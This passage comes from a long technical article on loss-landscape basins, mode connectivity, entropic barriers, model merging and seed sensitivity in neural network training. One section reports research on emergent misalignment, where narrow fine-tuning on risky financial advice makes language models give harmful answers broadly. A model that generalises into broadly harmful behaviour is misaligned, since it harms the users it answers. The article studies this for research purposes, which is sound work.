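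This evidence comes from one pair of each kind, and networks with low training loss could still do worse on other measures. The image generator's test loss reached 0.15 on the path, not much below the 0.18 on the elastic band's failed route. Yao and colleagues generated 1,000 images with each of 41 networks along the path, and the networks between the ends generally produced worse images than those at the ends. Performance on HANS also worsens along the curved paths between the fine-tuned BERT models.

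### How noise can favour one part of a flat valley

Ordinary training doesn't seem to follow low-loss paths, which is surprising if they are common. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, propose an explanation based on *curvature*, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights move off a path. A path can be like a valley whose floor is level from end to end but whose walls are steeper in the middle. Noise keeps pushing the weights up the walls, and the steeper the walls, the more strongly this drives the weights towards a wider part of the valley.

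Their simplest model has two weights and the loss

V(x, y) = g(y)x²/2

Here y is the position along the valley, x is the displacement across it, and g(y) is the curvature of the walls. The loss is zero everywhere on the floor, where x = 0. The slope of V gives the average motion, with noise added to both equations:

dx/dt = −g(y)x + noise

dy/dt = −½g′(y)x² + noise

If x changes much faster than y, it settles into random fluctuations around zero before y has moved far. For noise of strength T, the average of x² is then T/g(y). Substituting this average into the second equation gives a drift of

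−½g′(y) × T/g(y) = −(T/2) × d ln g(y)/dy

So y moves as if it were in a landscape of height (T/2) ln g(y), which is higher where the walls are steeper. Physicists call such a push *entropic* because it comes from differences in available room, not in energy (here, loss). An *entropic barrier* is a region of low loss but high curvature that training noise pushes a network away from.

Di Carlo and colleagues print the term as T ln g(y), without the factor of one half. The half in V seems to have dropped out when they took the slope. A second calculation confirms that the half belongs there. In the long run, the probability of finding the network at (x, y) is proportional to exp(−V/T), and adding this up over all x gives √(2πT/g(y)). The time spent at each y is therefore proportional to 1/√g(y), which agrees with the version that includes the half. *Mpemba Effect in Large-Language Model Training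 Dynamics* (2025) derives the same square root for a similar valley. Omitting the half doesn't change the direction of the push or affect the experiments, but it changes the predicted strength of the confinement.

Suppose the curvature across a valley is ten times as high in the middle as at the ends. The network then spends 1/√10, or about 0.32, times as long on a stretch in the middle as on an equal stretch near an end, which is too small a difference to confine it. But a real network has many directions across the valley, and their factors multiply. If the curvature rises tenfold in twenty of them, the ratio falls to 10⁻¹⁰. (Without the square root, it would be 10⁻²⁰.) The image networks in the experiments trained for about 39,000 steps, and in that time a network with this ratio would almost certainly never visit the middle. The tenfold rise and the twenty directions are invented numbers.

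The noise strength T does not appear in this ratio. Weaker noise reduces the push towards the ends, but it also shrinks the random steps that could carry the network over the middle, and the two effects cancel. Halving T in the model only doubles the wait for a crossing, but at an ordinary loss barrier, weaker noise makes the wait exponentially longer, as in the climate model that switched between warm and snowball states. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) makes the same point about training, where larger batches and smaller steps make loss barriers harder to cross.

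### What happened to networks placed on a path

To look for this effect in real networks, Di Carlo and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different seeds and joined pairs of them with the elastic band. The loss between the ends was often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply, both in the steepest direction and in total over all directions. On one path they also measured the leading curvatures separately, and all of them rose, which suggests that the many-directions case applies. The fall in loss doesn't explain the rise in curvature, because the loss soon levelled off while the curvature kept increasing.

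They then started networks at points along a path and trained them, moving each network back to the nearest point on the path every 15 steps. Moving it back after every step would have removed the effect, which takes several noisy steps to build up. The networks drifted to the nearer end of the path, and those that started farther from that end took longer. The loss rose slightly near the end, so the entropic push was stronger than the slope of the loss.

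The drift was faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates, even after Di Carlo and colleagues accounted for the longer steps that a larger learning rate produces. This is what one would expect if noise causes the drift. The drift also appeared to be stronger with Adam and with gradient descent with momentum, which carries over part of each previous step.

The valley model correctly predicts that drifting back takes longer with larger batches, but it underestimates how quickly the time grows. It treats noise as proportional to η/B, where η is the learning rate and B is the batch size, so the time should grow in proportion to B. The measured times grew roughly exponentially. One possible reason is the slight rise in loss near the end, which the push has to overcome and which matters more as the noise weakens. The model also assumes that noise is the same everywhere, while real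 training noise varies by direction and location.

In another experiment, pairs of runs shared their early training and then saw the data in different orders. Pairs that shared more training had a lower loss barrier on the straight line between the finished networks, but curvature still rose between them even when the loss was nearly flat. Di Carlo and colleagues conclude that entropic barriers outlast loss barriers and matter relatively more later in training. They compared the highest and lowest values on the line, separately for loss and for curvature. This shows which quantity varies more, but not which would impede a run more.

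Similar ideas have appeared for language models. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes training as fast motion across a steep valley and slow motion along the river at its bottom, and derives an entropic force that the fast motion exerts on the slow motion.

### Long residence, but no observed change of regime

This can reasonably be compared with an almost-intransitive climate. Lorenz preferred to use that term when the confinement has no obviously slow cause. That holds here, because the loss does not block the way and the push that confines the network comes from rapid fluctuations across the valley. In a valley with two wide ends and a narrow middle, the network would stay near one end for a long time and occasionally cross to the other. In the very long run, it would divide its time between the ends in the same way wherever it started, spending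 half its time near each if the ends were equal.

Experiments support only the first part of this. Di Carlo and colleagues report no network that moved from one end of a path to the other, with or without the constraint. Without it, the networks left the path and wandered in other directions. They might still have reached the other end eventually, or stayed near the first end permanently. The constrained runs show which way noise pushes a network on one path, but not how often an unconstrained network changes basins. Di Carlo and colleagues describe crossings as possible but extremely unlikely, and did not measure how long one would take.

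A free network can also take other routes. The elastic band method selects paths for low loss, not low curvature, so a longer path with lower curvature may exist. Di Carlo and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of paths could bias the result, though they found a similar rise in curvature on straight lines between related networks.

Garipov and colleagues came closest to producing a wandering run by repeatedly raising and lowering a network's learning rate late in training. Two snapshots from one such run disagreed on 14.6% of CIFAR-100 test images, while two independently trained networks disagreed on 20.0%. Much of the disagreement between runs can therefore arise within a single run. The remaining gap might mean that some differences between runs are permanent, or that 22 passes through the data were too few to erase them. The loss stayed low on the straight lines between successive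 snapshots, so there is no sign that the run jumped between basins. Even if it had, the changing learning rate might have been the cause.

Ordinary training makes a spontaneous change even less likely. The learning rate for Di Carlo's classifiers normally fell by a factor of five on four occasions, ending at 1/625 of its initial value. In the valley model, the drift per step is proportional to η²/B, so by the end it would be about 390,000 times slower than at the start. A trained network may stay where it is mainly because almost no noise remains. If so, the valley's curvature matters during training but does little to hold the network in place afterwards.

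It is also unclear whether the classifiers at the two ends of a path answer differently enough to count as different climates. Di Carlo and colleagues did not compare the classifiers' responses to unfamiliar images. They suggest that entropic barriers might keep training away from networks that merely memorize their examples, but leave this for future work.

Changing the batch size in very long runs, with a constant learning rate and the networks not tied to a path, would help to identify what holds them in place. In the simple models, doubling the batch size doubles the wait at a purely entropic barrier, but at a loss barrier it roughly squares the exponential factor in the wait. The exponential growth in the drift times suggests that real networks may well combine the two kinds of barrier.

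## Does the basin a network sits in tell how it will behave?

All three views describe basins, but a climate in Lorenz's sense is a pattern of behaviour. The number of basins would equal the number of climates of training only if networks in the same basin responded alike to unfamiliar inputs and networks in different basins responded differently. Each condition can hold or fail independently of the other, so there are four possible cases.

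| | Same behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | Different behaviour on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same basin | A network before and after gentle fine-tuning | Networks that differ only in the untrained weight w |
| Different basins | Reordered copies of one network | BERT networks from the two clusters |

All four cases exist, though only in small examples. The important questions are how common each case is among ordinarily trained networks and whether knowing a network's basin helps predict its answers.

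### Barriers between networks that rely on different cues

Aligning the neurons removes the loss barriers between reordered copies of one network, but networks may also reach the same behaviour in ways that reordering cannot match up. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares versions of Pythia-14M, a small language model, trained with different seeds. Their ability to handle ambiguous words developed similarly during training, but the attention heads most involved were in different layers. Reordering moves heads only within a layer, so these versions are not reordered copies of one another. This difference alone does not show whether loss barriers separate them.

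Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested whether barriers separate image networks that rely on different features. They added a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 photographs and set its position by class, so that a box in one spot might mean "aeroplane" and in another "cat". The box's position is much easier to learn than the shapes in the photographs, so networks trained on enough of these images classify mostly by the box. Networks trained on the plain photographs don't use the box.

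Lubana and colleagues compared the networks by changing one feature of the test images at a time. They removed the box, moved it to a random place, or kept it and swapped the photograph. A network is *invariant* to a change if it does not raise the network's loss, and two networks are *mechanistically similar* if they are invariant to the same changes. Moving the box made the box networks much worse but did not affect the photograph networks.

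Accuracy fell along the straight line between two ResNet-18 networks, one of each kind, even after their neurons were reordered. A simple curved path joined them without a barrier. Lubana and colleagues derive from earlier theorems that a low-loss path always exists between two large enough networks, whatever each relies on. A low-loss curve between two networks is therefore no evidence that they behave alike, though a low-loss straight line might be.

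The two kinds of network had different training data, which in Lorenz's terms means different outside conditions, so the experiment doesn't show that one training set can lead to both kinds.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the link. Lubana and colleagues took box networks and fine-tuned them on plain photographs for 100 passes through the data. With a small or medium learning rate, no barrier appeared between the fine-tuned network and the original, and both responded similarly to the changed images. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network ignored the box. (If the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and a change of behaviour. Such a network had learned nothing about photographs that it could reuse.)

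If barriers and behaviour change together, building a barrier on purpose should help change the behaviour. Lubana and colleagues tried this with a fine-tuning method that adds two terms to the loss. The first pushes the loss on images with boxes towards 1 at a random point on the line between the current network and the original. The second makes the network's internal signals more alike for images with and without boxes. The table gives accuracies for ResNet-18 networks trained first with boxes on 60% of the images, then fine-tuned on 2,500 images without boxes.

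| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning, small learning rate | Fine-tuning that builds a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain photograph | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Photograph with its usual box | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Photograph with a randomly placed box | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Box with a random photograph | 90.1% | 8.75% |

In the last row, the class that the box indicates counts as correct, so a network that ignores the box should score about 10%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box whenever there was one, though its score on plain photographs did not show this. The barrier-building method almost completely stopped this. Both added terms were necessary, because the barrier made the new network behave differently from the old one and the other term determined how. A barrier can therefore show that two networks differ, but not which rule each one follows. The method was less effective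 on harder problems. On CIFAR-100, when 90% of the original images had boxes, the fine-tuned network still chose the class the box indicated for 46% of the random photographs.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if no straight low-loss line joins two networks, even after allowing for the symmetries of their architecture, they must be mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simplified problem and a network with one hidden layer. Two networks that Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand seem to be a counterexample, since they give identical outputs but no reordering of their hidden units allows such a line between them. However, the conjecture is mainly about networks that gradient descent finds, and some other symmetry might allow a line between that pair.

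Narrow networks are a harder test. Kiss and colleagues found that large barriers remain between standard-width ResNet20 networks even after reordering. If the conjecture is right, either these networks rely on different features or a better alignment exists. This makes the conjecture hard to refute, as is the claim that all solutions share one basin.

The conjecture doesn't cover networks with no barrier between them. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for combining networks, nevertheless cite Lubana and colleagues for the reverse claim, that a low-loss straight line implies similar mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues write that their claims do not rule out such a line between dissimilar networks, and they expect one to be possible when the two mechanisms are about equally complex. The survey's reading has some basis, because Lubana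 and colleagues' summary table lists dissimilar networks as not connected by straight lines, apart from exceptions they call primarily theoretical. But networks in the same basin can differ in practice too.

### Different functions inside one basin

Benton and colleagues explored the low-loss region around a single trained network. They added further networks as the corners of a *simplex*, a shape such as a triangle or tetrahedron that contains every blend of its corners. They trained each new corner to minimize

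(average loss at five random points in the simplex) − λ log(volume of the simplex)

where λ sets the importance of the volume. The first term keeps the loss low throughout, while the second pushes the corners apart. A straight line between any two points in a simplex stays inside it, so a simplex with low loss everywhere lies in a single basin.

On a toy problem with two classes that form interlocking spirals, networks sampled from one tetrahedron all fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they placed the boundary between the classes in visibly different places, both among the training points and beyond them.

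This variety is also useful for classifying photographs. An *ensemble* averages the predictions of several networks, which helps only if the networks make different mistakes. An ensemble of three VGG16 networks had an error of about 6.2% on CIFAR-10. Benton and colleagues extended each network into a triangle, averaged the predictions of 25 networks drawn from the triangles, and reduced the error to about 5.7%. These ensembles also did better than ordinary ones on corrupted images, a mild form of out-of-distribution data. Because the volume term pushes training toward variety, these results show what a basin can contain, but ordinary training may never find most of it.

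*How Good is a Single Basin?* (Lion, Noci and colleagues, 2024) compared the variety within one basin with the variety across several, using ensembles of five ResNet20 networks. In one ensemble, the networks trained independently. In another, they shared the early part of training and then saw the data in different orders, which left them in one basin. On CIFAR-100, random blends of the independent networks were on average 68 percentage points less accurate than the networks themselves. Blends of the networks that shared early training were 0.9 points more accurate than those networks.

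In a third ensemble, the related networks also learned to imitate the predictions of independent ones, so that knowledge from other basins could enter the shared one. As a check, Lion and colleagues added the same imitation to the training of independent networks. The last column of the table shows the difference between the two columns before it.

| Five ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-100 | Average network | Ensemble | Gain |
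|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 |
| Independent, with imitation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 |
| One basin, with imitation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 |

Averaging the one-basin networks gained about half as much as averaging independent ones. The same calculation gives about 54% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, and about 72% on CIFAR-10. A single basin thus contains much, but not all, of the useful disagreement found among independent runs. Networks that shared more of their training were better connected and less varied.

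Lion and colleagues conclude from the imitation experiment that one basin can contain most of the knowledge in several. The ensemble scores support this, but they seem to have improved because imitation made each network better on its own. The gain from averaging fell slightly, from 2.39 to 2.23 points, and it fell in all six combinations of network design and dataset they report. The gain measures variety only indirectly, because better networks leave fewer mistakes to correct, but these results show no sign that imitation made the networks in one basin more varied.

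They also tried to bring the five independent networks into one basin by reordering their neurons. Even when they aligned all five jointly, the accuracy lost by blending fell only from 68 to 41 points. If reordering had brought them together, the basin would have contained five networks whose answers differed as much as before, because reordering doesn't change a network's answers. So the more completely the first view is right, the less we can learn about a network's behaviour from its basin. Very wide networks come close to this situation, because alignment largely removes the barriers between them. Yet Kiss and colleagues found that mixing the predictions of aligned networks as well as their weights improves accuracy. Mixing predictions would not help if the aligned networks already gave the same answers.

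Still, disagreeing about individual images is a weaker difference than following different rules. Neither Benton nor Lion reports a basin containing both a network that follows a box and one that follows the photograph.

### Repeated runs of more recent language models

The BERT clusters are the best evidence that a language model's basin can indicate its strategy, although RoBERTa had barriers without clear clusters. It is hard to tell whether newer models are more like BERT or RoBERTa, because most recent studies with many seeds have measured only behaviour.

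Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, provide the clearest examples of two-peaked scores. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions. English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The dog that can swim has barked" becomes "Has the dog that can swim barked?" A network that moves the first auxiliary verb would begin the question with "Can" instead. Every question in the training data fitted both rules, though other sentences in the data could favour one or the other.

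Researchers trained 80 networks in each setting. When 90% of those other sentences favoured the English rule, most six-layer networks scored 100% on test questions that distinguish the rules, while some scored 0%. The scores of three-layer networks formed a single peak around 70%, so these networks followed neither rule consistently. Even when all the other sentences favoured the English rule, some networks learned the wrong one. Networks that learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits also split into two groups on 40-digit numbers, one that did well and one that did badly.

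Pretraining a larger model 80 times would take a great deal of compute, so Zhao and colleagues instead started from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They made 80 versions of it, each with new random weights in the last attention layer and the output layer, and continued training each version on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

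When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, one group of networks scored near 0% on the exam, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. With 5% MMLU, nearly all scored near 0%, and with more than 20%, all reached about the guessing level or better. A version three times as large had no group near 0% at 10% MMLU. Zhao and colleagues also found two peaks in the distribution of exam loss across networks, so the split isn't just an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong.

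The Qwen result is weaker evidence for separate strategies than the result from the question-forming networks. The two groups differ mainly in whether they learned to answer in the required format, and the training data included exam questions. The studies are also not fully independent, since Naomi Saphra worked on those of Qwen, the BERT clusters and the bracket networks.

Ordinary pretraining runs look more alike. For each model size, van der Wal and colleagues compared the final accuracy of runs with different seeds on four common tests. Only two runs, both of models with 410 million weights, were more than two standard deviations from the average, and only those two had sudden spikes in their loss. But Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions from different seeds agree sooner and more reliably for frequent words and function words, such as "the", than for rare words and content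 words. A test score averaged over common cases could therefore miss lasting differences in unusual ones.

Kwok and colleagues measured barriers in pretrained models, including BERT and OLMo, a more recent language model. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, in that it took a much larger change in their weights to send two copies into different basins. But stability varied greatly between tasks, and further pretraining sometimes reduced it, which complicates the suggestion from RoBERTa that more pretraining would remove BERT's clusters. Kwok and colleagues also compared the networks' internal signals, but not the rules they followed on unfamiliar inputs.

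Separate solutions may also occur in *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave harmfully in general. If the examples are all risky financial advice, a model could fit them with a narrow solution, giving bad advice only about money, or with a broad one, giving harmful answers to all sorts of questions. As with the two rules for forming questions, the training data alone don't determine which one the model learns.

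In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a solution with less broad misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the learning rate in several ways, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behaviour on other questions. The largest such difference was small and kept shrinking as they collected more answers, as would be expected of a chance difference.

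They conclude that the runs may share one low point or may lie in different ones that all lead to broad misalignment. Blending the runs would help show which is true. By their account, Soligo and colleagues found that a narrow solution exists, but that the broad one is more efficient and more stable. If training almost always finds the same one of two possible solutions, its behaviour would have a single peak, like that of a transitive system, even if a barrier separated the two solutions in the landscape.

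The narrow solution may also be a stage of training rather than a separate basin. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models master their narrow task before they become broadly misaligned. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the task performance. The study found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights.

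The behaviour is hard to measure reliably. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that different judges give the same outputs substantially different scores. It also describes the reason for the broad generalization as still open. Comparing behaviour across basins would require a more stable measure.

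| Work | What differed between runs | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Juneja and colleagues | Seed for fine-tuning | Barriers and unfamiliar behaviour |
| Kwok and colleagues | Small changes to the weights | Barriers and internal signals |
| Zhao and colleagues | Seed for training or retraining | Behaviour |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Seed for pretraining | Behaviour (word predictions) |
| van der Wal and colleagues | Seed for pretraining | Behaviour (standard tests) |
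| Zhang and colleagues | Learning-rate schedule | Behaviour and training loss |

Only the BERT study in this table measured both barriers and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, and BERT dates from 2018.

### What a successful average shows

People who build language models often average the weights of several fine-tuned versions, a technique called *model merging*. This usually works when the versions come from one pretrained checkpoint, which many researchers take as evidence that they share a basin. Song and Zheng explain the success with a standard bound. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two networks and θ_avg is their average, then

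L(θ_avg) − ½[L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)] ≤ (K/8) × ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

K is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the networks. Halving the distance cuts the largest possible rise in loss to a quarter. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little, so versions of one checkpoint stay close together, and averaging their weights can't produce a network with much higher loss than theirs.

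The bound does not depend on the rules the networks follow, so two networks that learned different rules will merge well on familiar data if they are close enough and the loss curves gently enough. The bound also has to use the curvature of the loss on the data in question. A merge that is safe on familiar data may therefore do badly on unfamiliar data if the loss curves much more sharply there.

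A shared training history can explain a straight low-loss line between two networks, even if they use different strategies. Yao and colleagues note that such lines usually appear between networks that share an early part of training, or between independent networks after alignment. Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint share all of their pretraining.

The network that outputs u²p + wq, with u = 1 and q at zero throughout training, is an extreme case. Averaging the versions with w = 1 and w = −1 gives a network with w = 0, which makes no errors on familiar data. But on unfamiliar inputs where q is not zero, the merged network outputs p, while the originals output p + q and p − q. Testing on familiar data therefore can't show that the originals follow different strategies, or that the merged network follows a third.

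Merging also combines models fine-tuned for different tasks into one model that can do them all. The original models had different skills, so an average that works does not prove that they behaved alike.

A successful average is limited evidence even for a shared basin, because it tests only the midpoint of the line between the two networks. The loss could still rise between the midpoint and either end. Whether there is a barrier also depends on the definition. Song and Zheng count one only where the loss rises above the worse network's loss. If the end losses are 0.10 and 0.30 and the midpoint loss is 0.28, they would count no barrier there, whereas the formula based on the weighted average of the end losses gives a barrier of 0.08.

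### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment would have to measure barriers and behaviour in the same networks, and then change one while holding the other fixed. It could go like this:

1. Fine-tune at least 100 copies of one pretrained language model with different seeds, on data that fit two rules equally well. Continue until all the copies have about the same loss on familiar data.
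2. Align each pair of networks with methods that cover the symmetries of transformers, such as the one by Theus and colleagues.
3. Compute the convexity gap between every pair on familiar data, and sort the networks into basins before looking at their answers to diagnostic questions.
4. Use the basins to predict which rule each network follows. Compare the accuracy with predictions based only on the familiar loss or on the distance between the weights.
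5. Retrain networks that follow one rule to follow the other, while penalizing any rise in the familiar loss along the straight line back to the original network. Retrain further copies without the penalty for comparison.

The number of runs matters because one outcome may be rare. If it occurred in 12% of runs, like the smaller BERT cluster, five runs would miss it about 53% of the time, and twenty runs about 8% of the time. The networks that Zhao and colleagues trained to form questions would be an easy place to start, since different seeds already follow different rules. Eighty networks would give 3,160 pairs to blend.

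Step 4 would show whether basins predict behaviour, as they partly did for BERT. Step 5 would show whether a basin restricts behaviour. It reverses the fine-tuning method of Lubana and colleagues, which changes what a network relies on by building a barrier. If networks can switch rules without leaving their basin, the basin allows both rules, and any success in step 4 only reflects where training tends to stop. If they can switch only when the penalty is absent, the two rules probably occupy separate basins, at least for that model and task.

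## When is the basin chosen, and can later training leave it?

A network's basin can help predict its behaviour only once the run has settled in one. In an intransitive system without noise, the starting state determines the basin before the first step. Training has noise, which could determine the basin later or move the network out of it afterwards.

### The branching experiment

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, devised an experiment that dates the choice:

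1. Train one network for k steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Finish training the copies separately, each with its own random order of examples and its own random alterations to the images.
4. Measure the error along the straight line between the two finished networks.

A barrier means that the noise after step k was enough to send the copies to different basins. Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment for many values of k. They measured barriers by error rate instead of loss, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier.

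When k is zero, the copies start from the same random weights, so any barrier comes from noise alone. Between two copies of LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, the error rose by less than one point. For all the larger networks it rose to the level of random guessing, so one starting state led to different basins. Splitting the copies later removed the barrier. (An epoch is one pass through the training images.)

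| Network | Images | Split at which the barrier vanished | Share of training completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | Start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test images. On the training images, ResNet-50's barrier vanished at a later split, and Inception-v3's remained at the latest split tested.

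Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, which alone could explain the result. To check, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for the full length after the split, restarting the learning-rate schedule. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original runs.

So noise stops affecting the choice of basin early in training, though the network may not have reached that basin yet. The experiment compares only the two finished copies, and both could travel a long way after the split and still end up in the same region. When Di Carlo and colleagues repeated it, the entropic barriers between the copies outlasted the loss barriers, so confinement within the region may set in later.

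Frankle and colleagues applied the same test to pruned networks, which had most of their weights removed. These matched the full network's accuracy only when different data orders led to the same basin. A ResNet-20 with about 17% of its weights left, retrained from its initial values, was 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. Pruned networks whose basin depended on data order were therefore worse, whereas the two clusters of BERT networks did almost equally well on familiar sentences.

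### A change to one weight

In the branching experiment, noise keeps pushing the copies apart for the rest of training. Kwok and colleagues gave both copies the same noise, so the copies differ only by one small change made to one of them at a chosen step. Without that change, they finish training identical.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing the initial weights by 0.01% of their size at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier between two ResNet-20 networks. They then changed fewer and fewer weights, and a barrier still appeared when they changed only one. Computer hardware introduces much larger differences by itself, so running the same program twice with the same seed could lead to two different basins unless the programmer forces the hardware to compute everything in exactly the same way.

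This extreme sensitivity faded quickly. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when made only 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a change about 10% as large as the initial weights left any barrier. The direction of the change mattered little at the start but mattered later, so a network that resists one kind of disturbance may not resist another.

Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. The copies had started with their neurons in the same order, and Kwok and colleagues conclude that they probably learned different functions, though they can't rule out that a better alignment would lower the barriers. The copies' internal signals also differed more when the barrier between them was higher.

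Wider, shallower networks were less sensitive, and so were networks with a longer warm-up, the opening period in which the learning rate rises. Even together, these changes did not remove the barriers at the start. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports that larger batches make training more stable and weight decay makes it less stable, but the appendix reports the opposite for both.

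The one-weight network with valleys at u = 1 and u = −1 shows how training can be sensitive to small changes early on and stable later. With a step size of 0.1, a weight that starts at 0.001 grows by about a tenth at each step and ends at 1. Subtracting 0.002 at the start sends it to −1 instead. Without that change, the weight reaches 0.1 after about fifty steps, and then only subtracting more than 0.1 can send it to −1. The run starts close to the boundary between the two basins of attraction and moves away from it. Early sensitivity in real networks may have the same cause, which would fit the comparison with an intransitive system, but this is an inference.

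### Separation without exponential growth

Kwok and colleagues call this sensitivity the "butterfly effect", after the popular name for sensitivity in chaotic systems. It differs in one respect from the chaos Lorenz described. Errors in his atmosphere grow exponentially, so an error a thousand times smaller needs about ten more doublings, or 20 to 40 days, to reach the same size. In the one-weight network, the gap between two nearby runs also grows exponentially at first, by about a tenth per step.

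Kwok and colleagues looked for such growth in ResNet-20 and did not find it. The barrier and the distance between the two copies' weights both increased during training, but not exponentially. The curves for small and large initial changes were almost indistinguishable. A very short burst of exponential growth at the beginning might explain why the size of the change hardly mattered, but Kwok and colleagues leave the mechanism open.

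Their experiments with pretrained image networks show that weights can separate without entering different basins. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned two copies of it on CIFAR-10, and made the change almost at the start of fine-tuning. The finished copies were 39.4 units apart after a change of 0.001% of the size of the initial weights, and 40.4 units apart after a change a thousand times larger. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so the copies had stayed in one basin, much as two atmospheres can have different weather and the same climate. Calling this training chaotic but transitive is an inference, and would also require the copies to produce similar outputs for unfamiliar inputs.

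### More pretraining can bring the sensitivity back

Pretrained networks are much more stable than networks with random weights, and longer pretraining made fine-tuning even more stable for the ResNet-50 networks. Language models did not follow this pattern consistently.

Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five tasks, the barriers were largest for the version with the most pretraining, so the basin it would end up in was less certain. One of these tasks was QNLI, in which the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The 2-million-step version was also the most accurate on QNLI after fine-tuning, at 91%, compared with 89% and 84% for the other two.

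They repeated the test by fine-tuning OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems. They started from versions pretrained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. Longer pretraining again led to higher barriers. An image transformer with an extra stage of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as the same model without that stage. Each of these results is an average of only two runs.

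Kwok and colleagues speculate that a heavily pretrained model overfits its pretraining data and becomes brittle. They point out that, before any fine-tuning, the BERT model with the most pretraining scored lowest on the tasks in question. But on QNLI it scored 44%, and the others 52% and 54%. QNLI has only two possible answers, so all three were close to guessing, and their scores give little support to the explanation.

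*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the basin around a language model gradually widens during pretraining, and suggests that training on after the loss has levelled off could help the model keep its old skills during fine-tuning. This is compatible with the finding of Kwok and colleagues, although it appears to point the other way, because they tested whether two fine-tuned copies stay together rather than whether a model keeps its old skills. A model could keep all its old skills and still have several ways to learn a new task.

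So after pretraining, fine-tuning can still change which basin a language model ends up in, as it apparently did for the BERT networks that split into clusters.

### Grokking, a change in one direction

Grokking is a dramatic change late in training, but it would suggest almost-intransitivity only if the network later went back to memorizing.

Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) reproduced the standard example of grokking in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*. A small transformer learns to add two whole numbers between 0 and 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. It trains on half of the 9,409 possible sums and soon gets all of that half right. Much later, it begins to get the other half right too.

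Tian and colleagues explain this with two overlapping regions of weights, one where loss is low on the training sums and another where it is low on the held-out sums. Training first brings the weights into the first region, outside the overlap. There the network answers every training sum correctly but without full confidence, so the training loss can still fall. Further training moves the weights into the overlap.

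On this account, grokking doesn't require the network to cross a barrier in the training loss. Tian and colleagues used their layer-by-layer method to join independently trained networks for this task, and the loss stayed below 0.0015 along the path. They conjecture that all such networks lie in one connected region. However, the networks they joined had already learned the task. Measuring the loss along a straight line from a memorizing network to the same network after grokking would show whether grokking moves it between basins in the narrower sense.

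They could also prevent grokking by changing which sums the network saw. A random split often puts 3 + 5 in the training half and 5 + 3 in the held-out half. Tian and colleagues kept every such pair in the same half and left the architecture, the training settings and the amount of data unchanged. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, accuracy on the held-out sums stayed low. When they kept only about 70% of the pairs together, grokking gradually returned. (A random split keeps together about 50%.)

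The data therefore determined whether the regime changed. All ten runs behaved alike, so this experiment is not evidence that several climates are possible under the same conditions. It also does not prove that memorization would last forever.

Tian and colleagues also conclude that grokking cannot happen when the two regions coincide. This is nearly true by definition, since every network that fits the training sums would then fit the other sums too. Their more informative result comes from a harder task, computing powers. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. As the amount of data grew, the combinations that led only to memorization became rarer and finally disappeared, so more data had apparently removed one of the possible outcomes.

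### Behaviour that comes and goes

*Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (Xu, 2026) reports something closer to a returning regime. Xu trained a transformer with 51 million weights to continue short stories. In one training sequence out of ten, the model instead had to recall the value paired with a codeword. Xu then tested this recall with gaps between codeword and value that differed from those in training.

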